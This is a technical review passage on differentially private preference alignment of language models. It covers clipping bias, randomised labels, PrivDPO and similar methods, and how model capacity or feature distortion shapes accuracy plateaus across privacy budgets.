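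A higher threshold reduces the bias, but the noise has to grow in proportion to it. *Normalized/Clipped SGD with Perturbation for Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization* (2022) describes this trade-off. In the three-record example, a threshold C between 0 and 2 gives a bias of 1 − C/2. Suppose that privacy noise also leaves a random error in x with a standard deviation of C/(2ε). The mean squared error is then

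(1 − C/2)² + C²/(4ε²).

The table compares a fixed threshold of 1 with the best threshold at each budget.

| ε | Error with C = 1 | Best C | Error with best C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.02 |

With a fixed threshold, the error levels off at 0.25 as the privacy budget grows. The model can represent the right answer exactly, so this is not a capacity limit, although it looks like one. If the developer retunes the threshold for each budget, the error keeps falling.

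The best threshold depends on the budget, so a result at one budget may not hold at another. In the example, raising C from 1 to 2 more than triples the error at ε = 0.5 but almost removes it at ε = 8. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a higher threshold made private policy training worse, but they tested this only at ε = 1. Their experiment with Gemma used the same threshold at every budget.

Clipping can make the model overestimate how many annotators prefer the more popular reply. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the length of each record's gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the reply the annotator rejected. When the model correctly predicts 80%, records that favour B have gradients four times as long as those that favour A, which exactly balances their smaller number. Clipping shortens the longer gradients first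 and upsets this balance. If the threshold is 0.4 times the length of the difference between the two replies' features, training converges to a prediction of 90% instead of 80%.

This error would not lower preference accuracy, because A still gets the higher reward. Clipping bias lowers accuracy only when it changes which response gets the higher reward in some pairs. This can happen when different kinds of pairs affect the same weights during training.

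*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that the clipping threshold and the variation in gradients between records determine how much bias clipping causes. If gradients are distributed symmetrically around their average, clipping affects deviations in both directions equally and the errors cancel. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, found that gradients during private training were close enough to symmetric for clipping to work well in practice.

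Clipping also matters less once a model fits most records well and their gradients become short. But *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) reports that, in experiments with the best settings, clipping still affected a significant share of gradients when training converged. Preference data will probably keep some gradients long, because annotators disagree and no model can fit all their choices. None of these papers measured the bias from clipping in preference training, so its contribution to the plateaus in alignment studies is unknown.

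### The first experiments, with GPT-2

Research on this kind of private alignment began with Wu and colleagues in 2023. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 with LoRA and a private version of PPO.

Their first task was to complete IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A public sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so this task involved no human preferences. The second was to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model that they trained privately on human choices. The table gives the average reward after training.

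| Task and model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 1.47 | 2.35 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 3.10 |
| Reviews, GPT-2 Medium | 2.39 | 2.60 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.45 |
| Reviews, GPT-2 Large | 0.71 | 1.91 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Medium | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

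GPT-2 Large earned a reward of 3.32 on reviews without privacy and 3.38 at ε = 8, so privacy did not visibly reduce its reward at that budget. Wu and colleagues highlight its reward of 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.45 for the best non-private model, but that model is GPT-2 Medium.

GPT-2 Medium's reward on reviews stopped rising at ε = 4 and stayed flat up to ε = 10, about 0.5 below its non-private result. The model's capacity didn't cause this plateau, since the same model scored higher without privacy. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.17 at ε = 4, ε = 8 and without privacy.

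Besides noise and clipping, the private and non-private runs differed in how they used the data. Private training used half of it for initial ordinary fine-tuning and the other half for PPO, whereas non-private training used all of it in both stages. Wu and colleagues also tuned the hyperparameters only at ε = 4. If a budget of 8 works best with a different learning rate, their curve would flatten too early. They attribute GPT-2 Large's poor results at small budgets to the same lack of tuning.

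They did rule out one possible cause, the number of passes over each batch. Non-private PPO made four passes, while the private version made one to keep the privacy accounting simple. For the smallest model at ε = 4, one, two and four passes gave almost the same reward, between 2.72 and 2.74.

On summaries, the private models levelled off at about half the non-private reward or slightly more. At ε = 1, private PPO made all three models worse than they were after the initial fine-tuning. Short training may explain part of the gap. Limited computing power allowed only one pass of private PPO, or about 780 updates, compared with about 50,000 for the non-private runs. On reviews, the two numbers were much closer, at about 4,900 and 6,250.

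The measure also favours the non-private models. Wu and colleagues scored all the summaries with the non-private reward model, which they had also used to train the non-private policies. Those policies could learn to exploit that model's mistakes, while the private policies learned from a different reward model. The true gap in quality may therefore be smaller than the gap in reward.

### A sweep up to the non-private level

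In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested more privacy budgets and included a run without privacy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, using both DPO and PPO. They also compared DP-SGD with DP-Adam and DP-AdamW, private versions of the Adam and AdamW optimisers.

The measure was the average score a public reward model gave to answers to 300 prompts. This score is not preference accuracy, and it can keep rising after the ranking of replies stops changing. The table shows the scores for LLaMA trained with DPO.

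| ε | DP-AdamW | DP-Adam | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.598 | 1.563 | 1.525 |
| 1 | 1.493 | 1.461 | 1.498 |
| 2 | 1.702 | 1.672 | 1.589 |
| 3 | 1.881 | 1.853 | 1.686 |
| 4 | 1.879 | 1.848 | 1.637 |
| 5 | 1.880 | 1.848 | 1.612 |
| 10 | 1.874 | 1.839 | 1.602 |
| No privacy | 1.873 | 1.843 | 1.647 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with DP-AdamW, the score rose by 0.209 from ε = 1 to ε = 2 and by 0.180 from ε = 2 to ε = 3, then fell by 0.002 from ε = 3 to ε = 4. These gains came slightly earlier than the range of 2 to 4 where they write that the largest gains occur.

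From ε = 3 onwards, DP-AdamW scores about 1.88, almost the same as the non-private score of 1.87. If the figures are right, privacy noise no longer limits the model there, and the private and non-private runs share some other limit. It could be the model's capacity, the training data, the number of steps or the way the reward model scores answers. Clipping could also contribute if the non-private run kept the threshold of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used for private training, but they don't specify whether it did.

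DP-SGD levelled off between 1.60 and 1.69, and removing privacy didn't raise its score above that range. This plateau came from optimisation rather than limited capacity, because DP-AdamW reached 1.87 with the same model and data. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three optimisers, although plain SGD usually needs a much higher rate than Adam. A non-private run that matches the private plateau therefore doesn't establish a capacity limit unless both runs are well optimised.

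The exact figures are hard to rely on. Chen and colleagues report no error bars, so it isn't clear which small differences are real. Every optimiser also scores higher at ε = 0 than at ε = 1. At ε = 0 the model can't learn anything from the private data, so private training at ε = 1 appears to have done more harm than good.

The amount of noise is also unclear. The paper describes clipping the gradient of a whole batch instead of each record's gradient, and its formula for the noise gives a multiplier of about 7 for ε = 3 over three passes. The noise in each parameter would then be about seven times the length of the entire clipped gradient. It would be very surprising if a model with billions of parameters could match non-private training with that much noise. Elsewhere, the paper mentions a different accounting method, which could allow much less noise.

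For DeepSeek, the PPO score is exactly 0.0250 below the DPO score at all eight settings, with both DP-Adam and DP-SGD. Separate training runs would almost never differ by the same amount to four decimal places, so these scores can't count as independent confirmation of the LLaMA curve.

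## Experiments that randomise the preference labels

As the privacy budget grows, randomised response soon leaves the training data almost identical to the original data. Accuracy therefore levels off near the score of the same model trained without privacy, whatever its capacity.

### How flipping shrinks the dataset

Write a choice as +1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. If 80% of annotators prefer the first, the average choice is 0.6. Randomised response flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which divides the average by

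c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, c(ε) is 2.16, so the average falls from 0.6 to 0.28. A developer who knows ε can multiply the average by c(ε) to recover 0.6, but this also multiplies the variance of its random error by c(ε)². As a result, n randomised labels are worth about n/c(ε)² true ones. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* gives n/c(ε)² as the effective sample size. The table applies this formula to a dataset of 32,000 pairs, the size that Cho and Sun used.

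| ε | Labels flipped | c(ε)² | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 16.7 | 1,920 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7 | 6,830 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 | 18,560 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.08 | 29,740 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.001 | 31,960 |

For small budgets, c(ε)² is close to 4/ε², so doubling ε has about the same effect as having four times as much data. For large budgets, it is close to 1 + 4e^−ε, so each extra unit of ε removes almost two thirds of the remaining loss. The noise in DP-SGD does not decline exponentially as ε grows.

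The factor c(ε)² is exact for pairs on which annotators split evenly. When 99% of annotators agree, the true labels vary little, so even a few flips add a lot of variance relative to what was there. At ε = 4, flipping then multiplies the variance by 2.9, instead of the 1.08 given by c(ε)². At ε = 8, it multiplies the variance by only 1.03. A dataset with very consistent annotators should therefore reach its plateau at a somewhat larger budget.

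The next table gives rough figures from applying the earlier least-squares estimate to randomised labels. As before, the linear head has 2,048 weights and would be right 62.5% of the time with unlimited data.

| ε | Accuracy with 32,000 pairs | Accuracy with 320,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53.5% | 58.4% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 61.8% |
| 4 | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| 8 | 59.7% | 62.1% |
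| No privacy | 59.7% | 62.1% |

Both curves are nearly flat from ε = 4 onwards. The head is the same in each, so the 2.4-point difference between the plateaus comes entirely from the amount of data.

### The factor c(ε)² in the theory

*SquareχPO* trains on randomised labels with a squared loss. It compares the model's predicted average choice, a number between −1 and 1, with the randomised label multiplied by c(ε). If the developer picks from a finite set H of candidate functions, the squared error is at most of order

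c(ε)² · log|H| / n.

The logarithm of the number of candidates measures the size of the model class. For a linear model with d features, d replaces this logarithm, up to logarithmic factors.

The paper also gives a bound for central privacy, which protects the text as well as the label. Privacy adds a term of order log|H|/(nε) to the error. Ignoring constants, the total error is the non-private error times 1 + 1/ε, compared with c(ε)² for randomised labels. At ε = 1 the factors are 2 and 4.7, so the central method does better. At ε = 4 they are 1.25 and 1.08, and randomised labels do better because their noise disappears faster as ε grows. The central method is mainly of theoretical interest because it has to draw a model at random from the whole class, which is impractical when the class is large.

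Chowdhury and colleagues had obtained only a weaker guarantee for ordinary log loss and designed a corrected loss instead. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) shows that log loss can match the squared loss's rate without this correction if the likelihood accounts for the flips. If q is the flip probability and P is the model's probability for the observed label, training maximises the logarithm of (1 − q)P + q(1 − P). The squared error is again proportional to c(ε)²/n.

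Weng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic preferences between risky and cautious financial answers to compare the log loss, the corrected loss and the squared loss. At ε = 0.5, the trained models beat the starting model in roughly 64% to 66% of comparisons, averaged over five seeds. The differences between losses were well within the spread across seeds. The experiment used only one budget, so it can't show where accuracy flattens.

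All these bounds assume realizability. Weng and colleagues note that without this assumption their bounds include a separate term for approximation error, so model capacity can still limit the accuracy reached at the plateau.

Mislabelled data can also limit how far the error falls. If a share α of the labels is corrupted before randomisation, Weng and colleagues bound the loss in average reward, for the squared loss, by a quantity of order c(ε)√(log|Π|/n) + α, where Π is the set of candidate policies. Raising ε or adding data shrinks only the first term. If the corruption happens after randomisation, the second term becomes c(ε)α, because the developer's correction for the flips also magnifies the corruption. At ε = 1, corrupting 5% of labels after randomisation adds about as much to the bound as corrupting 11% beforehand.

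### A survey experiment with budgets up to the hundreds

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* tests randomised response with privacy budgets large enough to match the non-private result. The data come from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The researchers had a language model reword each of 94 survey questions 20 times, which gave 1,500 training examples and 380 test examples, with all versions of a question in the same set. They then trained models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to predict the median answer of the people surveyed. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted and correct answers, as a share of the answer scale.

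For a question with K possible answers, randomised response changes the label with probability (K − 1)/(e^ε + K − 1). With four answers, this is 52% at ε = 1, 5% at ε = 4 and 0.04% at ε = 9. At ε = 9, the expected number of changed labels among 1,500 is about 0.6, and it would be only 1.7 if every question had ten answers. The error fell quickly at budgets below 10 and then settled at the non-private level, as expected from these probabilities.

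The other two private methods either levelled off at a different point or kept improving. The table gives the lowest error each method reached with the larger model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | Lowest error | Budget ε | Compared with no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | None | Same |
| Randomised response | 0.0891 | 16 | 3% lower |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 | 41% higher |
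| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 513 | 58% higher |

At ε = 16, randomised response did slightly better than training without privacy, but the chance that it changed even one label is well below 1%. The two runs almost certainly had the same labels, so the difference must come from randomness in training or from picking the best of many results. Each setting was run only once, so a difference of about 3% between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

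The exponential mechanism stopped improving at around ε = 10. At large budgets it almost always picks the most common answer, but the main experiment counted the median as correct. The plateau therefore comes from this mismatch, not from the model's capacity. It comes surprisingly late, though. Under the paper's formula, an answer with 20 more supporters than the next is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen at ε = 1, so the curve should flatten well before ε = 10 unless the groups were tiny or the experiment scaled ε differently.

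DP-SGD was still improving slowly at budgets far too large to offer meaningful privacy. Either the remaining noise or the clipping could have kept its error high.

The researchers also trained a model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion-poll questions from many countries. They scored the model on how closely it matched the human answers, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after non-private training. With randomised response, it was 0.748 at ε = 1, 0.836 at ε = 5, 0.846 at ε = 10 and 0.843 at ε = 20. At ε = 5, private training achieved about 96% of the improvement from non-private training.

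A limit on what the model can represent doesn't explain the plateau either. Models trained with large budgets gave their top answer an average probability of 0.75, when the human figure was 0.58. Models trained with stronger privacy gave theirs less than 0.51 on average, so the same architecture could produce less extreme distributions.

### PrivDPO

Ordinary DPO on flipped labels is biased, because the flips make people's preferences look weaker than they are. Jiang and colleagues remove this bias with PrivDPO, which relies on the form of the DPO gradient. For one pair, that gradient is −βψv, where v is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response, and ψ is the probability, according to DPO's implicit reward, that the rejected response is better.

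If the annotator had made the opposite choice, the gradient would be −β(ψ − 1)v. The direction v depends only on the text and the model, so the private label affects nothing except whether the coefficient is ψ or ψ − 1. PrivDPO hides the difference by replacing ψ with a random number:

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

The average of this number is exactly ψ. The opposite label gives the same two possible gradients with their probabilities swapped. Since one probability is e^ε times the other, the update satisfies label privacy.

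For example, at the start of training ψ is 0.5 for every pair. At ε = 1, PrivDPO uses a coefficient of 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%, for an average of 0.5. Ordinary DPO with randomised response uses 0.5 and −0.5 with the same probabilities, for an average of only 0.23. PrivDPO changes the coefficient by multiplying the pair's loss by a random weight before computing the gradient. Unlike DP-SGD, it doesn't handle each pair's gradient separately, so it adds almost no training time.

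Jiang and colleagues argue that processing flipped labels afterwards can't remove the bias, but a standard correction does exactly that. For labels flipped with known probability q, the corrected loss is

[ (1 − q) · loss(observed label) − q · loss(opposite label) ] / (1 − 2q).

This loss has the same gradient as PrivDPO's. Flipping the labels once and using this loss would also allow any number of passes through the data without using more of the privacy budget. PrivDPO draws new random numbers on each pass, so two passes at ε = 1 use a total budget of 2. Jiang and colleagues made only one pass, so this difference doesn't matter in their experiments.

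They trained three models on HH-RLHF. The table shows preference accuracy.

| Model | Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Randomised response, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | DPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's accuracy is between five and six points below that of non-private DPO. At ε = 1, the gap is 1.2 points for Qwen, 1.3 for Llama and 2.7 for Pythia. DP-SGD reached only 55% with the same Qwen model at ε = 16, though it protected the text as well as the labels. Each model's accuracy approaches its own non-private score, and those scores differ by almost four points.

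These results all use a single random seed. In preliminary runs with other seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point, so the gaps for Qwen and Llama at ε = 1 could be due to chance. The private and non-private models also trained differently before DPO. The non-private model trained only on preferred responses, which would reveal the labels, so the private models trained equally on both responses.

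Jiang and colleagues also tested Qwen at ε = 1.5 and ε = 2, and report that accuracy kept rising steadily. The variance that PrivDPO adds to the coefficient is e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², which falls from 0.92 at ε = 1 to 0.18 at ε = 2 and 0.02 at ε = 4. Most of the remaining gain should therefore come before ε = 2, but the experiment didn't test large enough values of ε to show a plateau.

PrivDPO's advantage over randomised response is larger than expected from the mathematics. At the start of training, PrivDPO's gradients are exactly c(ε) times as large as those of randomised response, but the AdamW optimiser largely cancels a constant factor, so the two methods should begin almost identically and diverge only as ψ moves away from 0.5. Qwen's average reward margin at ε = 1 was 0.316 with PrivDPO and 0.109 with randomised response. Details of the training set-up may account for part of the difference.

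Answer quality may level off at a different privacy budget from preference accuracy. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare answers from models trained with PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 with answers from non-private DPO models. The PrivDPO version of Qwen won 48.7% of comparisons, although its preference accuracy was 5.4 points lower than the non-private version's. The PrivDPO version of Pythia won only 40.2%. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, all three PrivDPO models won between 49.1% and 49.6%.

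A larger privacy budget may still weaken privacy after accuracy has stopped rising. To test for memorised labels, Jiang and colleagues measured how much training improved an attacker's guesses, and compared the improvement on training pairs with that on test pairs. On HH-RLHF, the improvement was larger on training pairs by 9.76 percentage points for non-private DPO, 0.01 for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 and 0.58 for PrivDPO at ε = 1. This was only one simple attack, but the result suggests that a model can learn most of the useful signal without memorising individual labels.

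### A larger gap that mixes several causes

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* also tests randomised response on HH-RLHF, using 38,821 pairs from the helpfulness part and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained a reward model on randomised labels, then used PPO to train the language model against it. They measured success by win rate on the test set.

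| Method | Effective number of pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 0.538 |
| Private method, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 0.530 |
| Private method, ε = 0.5 | 2,330 | 0.554 |
| Private method, ε = 2 | 22,520 | 0.607 |
| DPO without privacy | 38,821 | 0.704 |

At ε = 0.1, 47.5% of the labels are flipped and the whole dataset is about as informative as 97 pairs with unflipped labels, so it isn't surprising that training did not improve the model. The win rate rose by more than five points between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2. With 2,313 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so that rise is probably real, but the difference between the starting model and the private model at ε = 0.5 may be noise.

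Even at ε = 2, the private method was almost ten points below non-private DPO. The researchers suggest that the randomised labels and a deliberately cautious estimate of the reward both limited what the private method could learn. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of privacy, because the two methods differ in much more than the labels. The private method used PPO instead of DPO, with 500 rounds of 16 responses, each no longer than 64 tokens.

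The reward model may also have memorised some of the wrong labels. The researchers first trained only its head, then trained all its weights for five passes over the data. At ε = 2, about 12% of the labels were wrong. Running the same method on the original labels would show how much of the gap comes from privacy. Without that run, the experiment doesn't show where the private curve flattens or how high its plateau would be.

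### Replacing the noisiest labels

*PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is one of several methods that try to improve results under a small privacy budget. It splits the preference data in half, trains a model on randomised labels from the first half, and uses that model to predict the labels of the second half. For each pair in the second half, it combines the model's prediction with the randomised label by maximum likelihood, then trains the final model on the result.

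When the prediction and the randomised label disagree, maximum likelihood picks the more reliable of the two. The prediction is therefore useful only if the model is right more often than randomised response keeps the true label. That requires an accuracy above 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 62% at ε = 0.5, 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2. Most models trained on HH-RLHF score between 60% and 72%, so on that dataset the method can help at very small budgets but should make little difference from ε = 1 onwards.

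The reported results fit this pattern. In experiments with GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B, Teku and colleagues found win rates at ε = 0.1 up to 2.5 times those of randomised response and up to three times those of DP-SGD. They say the method does best when privacy is strict. Improving results only at small budgets flattens an accuracy curve by raising its left end, without changing what the model can represent.

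Teku and colleagues point out that small budgets matter more if each annotator labels many pairs, because the privacy losses add up. A budget of 4 per label may be enough to reach the plateau, but an annotator who judged 50 pairs would have a total budget of 200.

### Randomising a ranking

Annotators sometimes rank a whole list of responses instead of choosing between two. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to release such rankings under local privacy. The annotator's device keeps the ranking and sends the developer only a noisy list of the top responses. Training then treats the listed responses as desirable and the rest as undesirable.

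Moving one item in the ranking can change two labels, so ordinary randomised response gives each item only half the budget. The flip probability is therefore 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), and the curve flattens only at twice the budget. Chen and colleagues instead propose choosing the whole top group at once, favouring groups whose members rank highly. Mistakes then tend to involve responses near the cut-off. The table gives the flip probabilities from their formula for eight responses, four of them in the top group.

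| Position in the true ranking | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st or 8th | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 2nd or 7th | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 3rd or 6th | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| 4th or 5th | 31.9% | 13.3% |
| Average | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Randomised response, any position | 11.9% | 1.8% |

At ε = 4, the new method makes slightly more mistakes on average than randomised response, but it rarely mislabels the best or worst responses. At ε = 8, it makes about twice as many mistakes as randomised response, so its labels become accurate more slowly as the budget grows.

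Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B on about 60,000 ranked lists. Their method had a higher average win rate than randomised response at every budget they tested, and the improvement was larger for the smaller model. They attribute the improvement to which responses are mislabelled, since swapping two responses of similar quality does less harm than labelling the best response as bad.

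## Experiments that change the representation at a fixed budget

The most direct test of a capacity limit is to change the features or the trainable weights while keeping the privacy budget ε and the preference pairs fixed, and see whether the plateau moves. If it rises, the cause can't be less annotator disagreement or a larger ε, since neither has changed.

A model can score higher at one budget without having a higher plateau. In the accuracy formula from the theory section, τ is the budget at which privacy noise is as large as the rest of the learned signal. Suppose two models both level off at 65%, but τ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. At ε = 0.5, the first scores 60.4% and the second 64.7%. The second scores about four points higher only because it reaches the same plateau at a smaller budget. To rule this out, an experiment needs to run each model without privacy or at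 several budgets.

### Larger models under PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues came close to this design when they trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on HH-RLHF at ε = 0.5. They compared PrivDPO, which hides each choice by randomly rescaling the pair's loss, with ordinary randomised response.

| Parameters | PrivDPO accuracy | PrivDPO reward margin | Randomised response accuracy | Randomised response reward margin |
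|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 59.4% | 0.154 | 58.6% | 0.040 |
| 7 billion | 63.2% | 0.383 | 58.9% | 0.085 |
| 14 billion | 65.6% | 0.388 | 59.1% | 0.081 |
| 32 billion | 65.2% | 0.358 | 55.5% | 0.056 |

PrivDPO's accuracy rose by 6.2 points between 3 and 14 billion parameters. At 32 billion it was 0.4 points lower, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Removing privacy altogether raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points, to 64.8%, which is about as much as increasing the model to 14 billion parameters did at this budget.

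PrivDPO suits this kind of test because its noise doesn't grow with the number of trained weights. At ε = 0.5, the 161,000 training pairs are about as informative as 9,600 pairs with true labels, at every model size. With DP-SGD, going from 3 to 32 billion trained weights would have more than tripled the norm of the noise vector.

Still, these results don't establish that the plateau moved, because the larger models may just need a smaller budget to reach a similar one. The smallest model's accuracy is still rising steeply at ε = 0.5, since it reached 63.6% at ε = 1. Jiang and colleagues give no non-private scores for the larger models. The 14-billion-parameter model's plateau is presumably no lower than its private score of 65.6%, but that is only 0.8 points above the smallest model's non-private score, and each figure comes from a single seed.

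A larger Qwen model starts with better features and has more weights to train, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Better features can also reduce sampling error, because a model that already clearly represents helpfulness or harm needs fewer examples to learn which one annotators reward. That reduction in error would matter a good deal with the equivalent of 9,600 pairs.

Training also moved the models by different amounts. Jiang and colleagues trained every model for one pass over the data, with the same learning rate and batch size. The same number of steps moved the 7-billion-parameter model much further, giving it a reward margin two and a half times the smaller model's. Training may have stopped too early for the smallest model, whose margin doubled when ε rose from 0.5 to 1, although the average gradient is the same at both budgets. One likely reason is that PrivDPO's random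 rescaling makes individual gradients larger at small budgets. AdamW then scales its steps down, so the model learns less in a fixed number of steps.

The results for randomised response are harder to explain by capacity. These models had the same features, trainable weights and pairs as the PrivDPO models, but their accuracy stayed near 59% and then dropped at 32 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model can represent a reward that ranks 65% of pairs correctly, because training it with PrivDPO produced one. If Jiang and colleagues had tested only randomised response, a reader might have concluded that capacity didn't matter.

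The larger models may also benefit from prior exposure to the data. Qwen's developers haven't fully disclosed their instruction-tuning data, and Jiang and colleagues can't rule out overlap with public alignment datasets. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training text, so any overlap could help them more.

Larger pretrained models had already helped private training outside alignment. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reports that larger models, combined with tighter privacy accounting and methods that train few weights, approached the performance of non-private models.

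### Training the head or the whole network

A cleaner comparison starts from one pretrained network and changes only which weights are trained. Linear probing trains only the final linear layer, and full fine-tuning trains every weight. *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in theory and on image classification.

Their theory uses a network with two linear layers, f(x) = ⟨v, Bx⟩. The matrix B turns d inputs into k features, and v is the head. Let γ be the error of the best head on the pretrained features, which plays the role of capacity error, and let σ² be the variance of the privacy noise. After long training, their upper bound on the loss from linear probing settles at

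γ + kσ².

For full fine-tuning, the bound settles at

σ² · ( (1 + d)m + d ) / c.

Here m measures how strongly the inputs predict the labels, and c depends mainly on the size of the head's starting weights. The second bound has no γ, because full training can replace the features, but its noise term grows with the number of inputs instead of the number of features.

For example, with 1,000 inputs, 10 features, m = 1, and starting head weights whose squares sum to 50, the bound at σ² = 0.0001 is γ + 0.0010 for linear probing and 0.0041 for full fine-tuning, so linear probing has the lower bound if γ is below 0.0031. Halving σ² also halves that threshold, so features that are good enough to give linear probing the lower bound at a small privacy budget may not be at a larger one.

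Both formulas are upper bounds, so, as Ke and colleagues point out, they can't prove that either method is better. The comparison also favours linear probing somewhat, because the model of full fine-tuning gives the head d times as much noise variance. The theory also leaves out clipping.

The experiments used ordinary DP-SGD. The next table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and then trained privately on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The middle option trains the head for five passes over the data, then the whole network for five more.

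| Noise scale σ | Head only | Head first, then everything | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no privacy) | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 60.8% | 40.7% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |

The accuracy curves for training only the head and training the whole network cross between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, at about 0.2 if accuracy changes linearly over that range. Ke and colleagues report the noise scale instead of ε. If σ is the usual noise multiplier, σ = 1 corresponds to an ε of roughly 1 in this set-up, and σ = 0.3 to an ε in the tens. The curves would then cross at an ε far above the budgets in most alignment studies. At ε ≈ 1, training only the head would be better by almost 30 points.

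Without privacy, full fine-tuning beat training only the head on the other three networks tested at several noise levels, but it lost at the smallest amount of noise tried. The noise level at which training only the head becomes better depends on the network, the data and the batch size, so none of these values carries over directly to language models.

### A flat curve below the ceiling, and one near it

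With the ResNet-50 features frozen, cutting the noise from σ = 1 to σ = 0.1 raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The same head on the same features reached 82.4% without privacy, 21 points higher, so this plateau was far below the limit of the features, although a capacity limit would produce a similar curve.

The remaining noise is an unlikely cause, since reducing it tenfold barely changed accuracy. Clipping is a more likely one, since every private run uses it and the non-private run does not. Poorly chosen training settings could also contribute, although Ke and colleagues tried three learning rates for each method. Clipping may also have limited the accuracy of Cho and Sun's Gemma head.

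Ke and colleagues trained MobileNet-v3, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 and then adapted it to another ten-class image dataset. The result was much closer to a true capacity ceiling.

| MobileNet-v3 | Head only | Head first, then everything | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 71.1% | 71.3% | 77.0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 69.3% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| σ = 1 | 69.3% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| σ = 5 | 67.1% | 65.6% | 43.6% |

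Removing privacy raised the head's accuracy by less than two points, and training every weight without privacy added another six. Even at σ = 0.5, training the head first and then the whole network gave 72.0%, slightly more than the head alone achieved without privacy. The frozen features therefore limited accuracy, and changing them helped despite the extra noise. Cho and Sun's explanation predicts this pattern for Gemma, but they have no comparable runs.

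### How private training damages features

Full fine-tuning starts from the same features as linear probing, so its poor results under heavy noise mean that training made the network worse. Ke, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this "feature distortion" in *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion* and trace it to a mismatch between the pretrained features and a randomly initialized head.

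The mismatch matters because, in the two-layer network, the update to each feature is proportional to the head's weight on that feature times the prediction error. Suppose one feature predicts the label well and another is useless, and the random head gives them weights of 0.2 and −1. Training then changes the useless feature five times as much as the good one, in a direction set by the random head. This can also happen without privacy, but DP-SGD adds noise to the weights behind both features at every step.

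Training the head first reduces the distortion. The head learns to put more weight on the good feature, and the prediction error falls. When the whole network is then trained, the updates are smaller and go mostly to features that matter. Ke and colleagues prove that this order reduces the distortion in their model.

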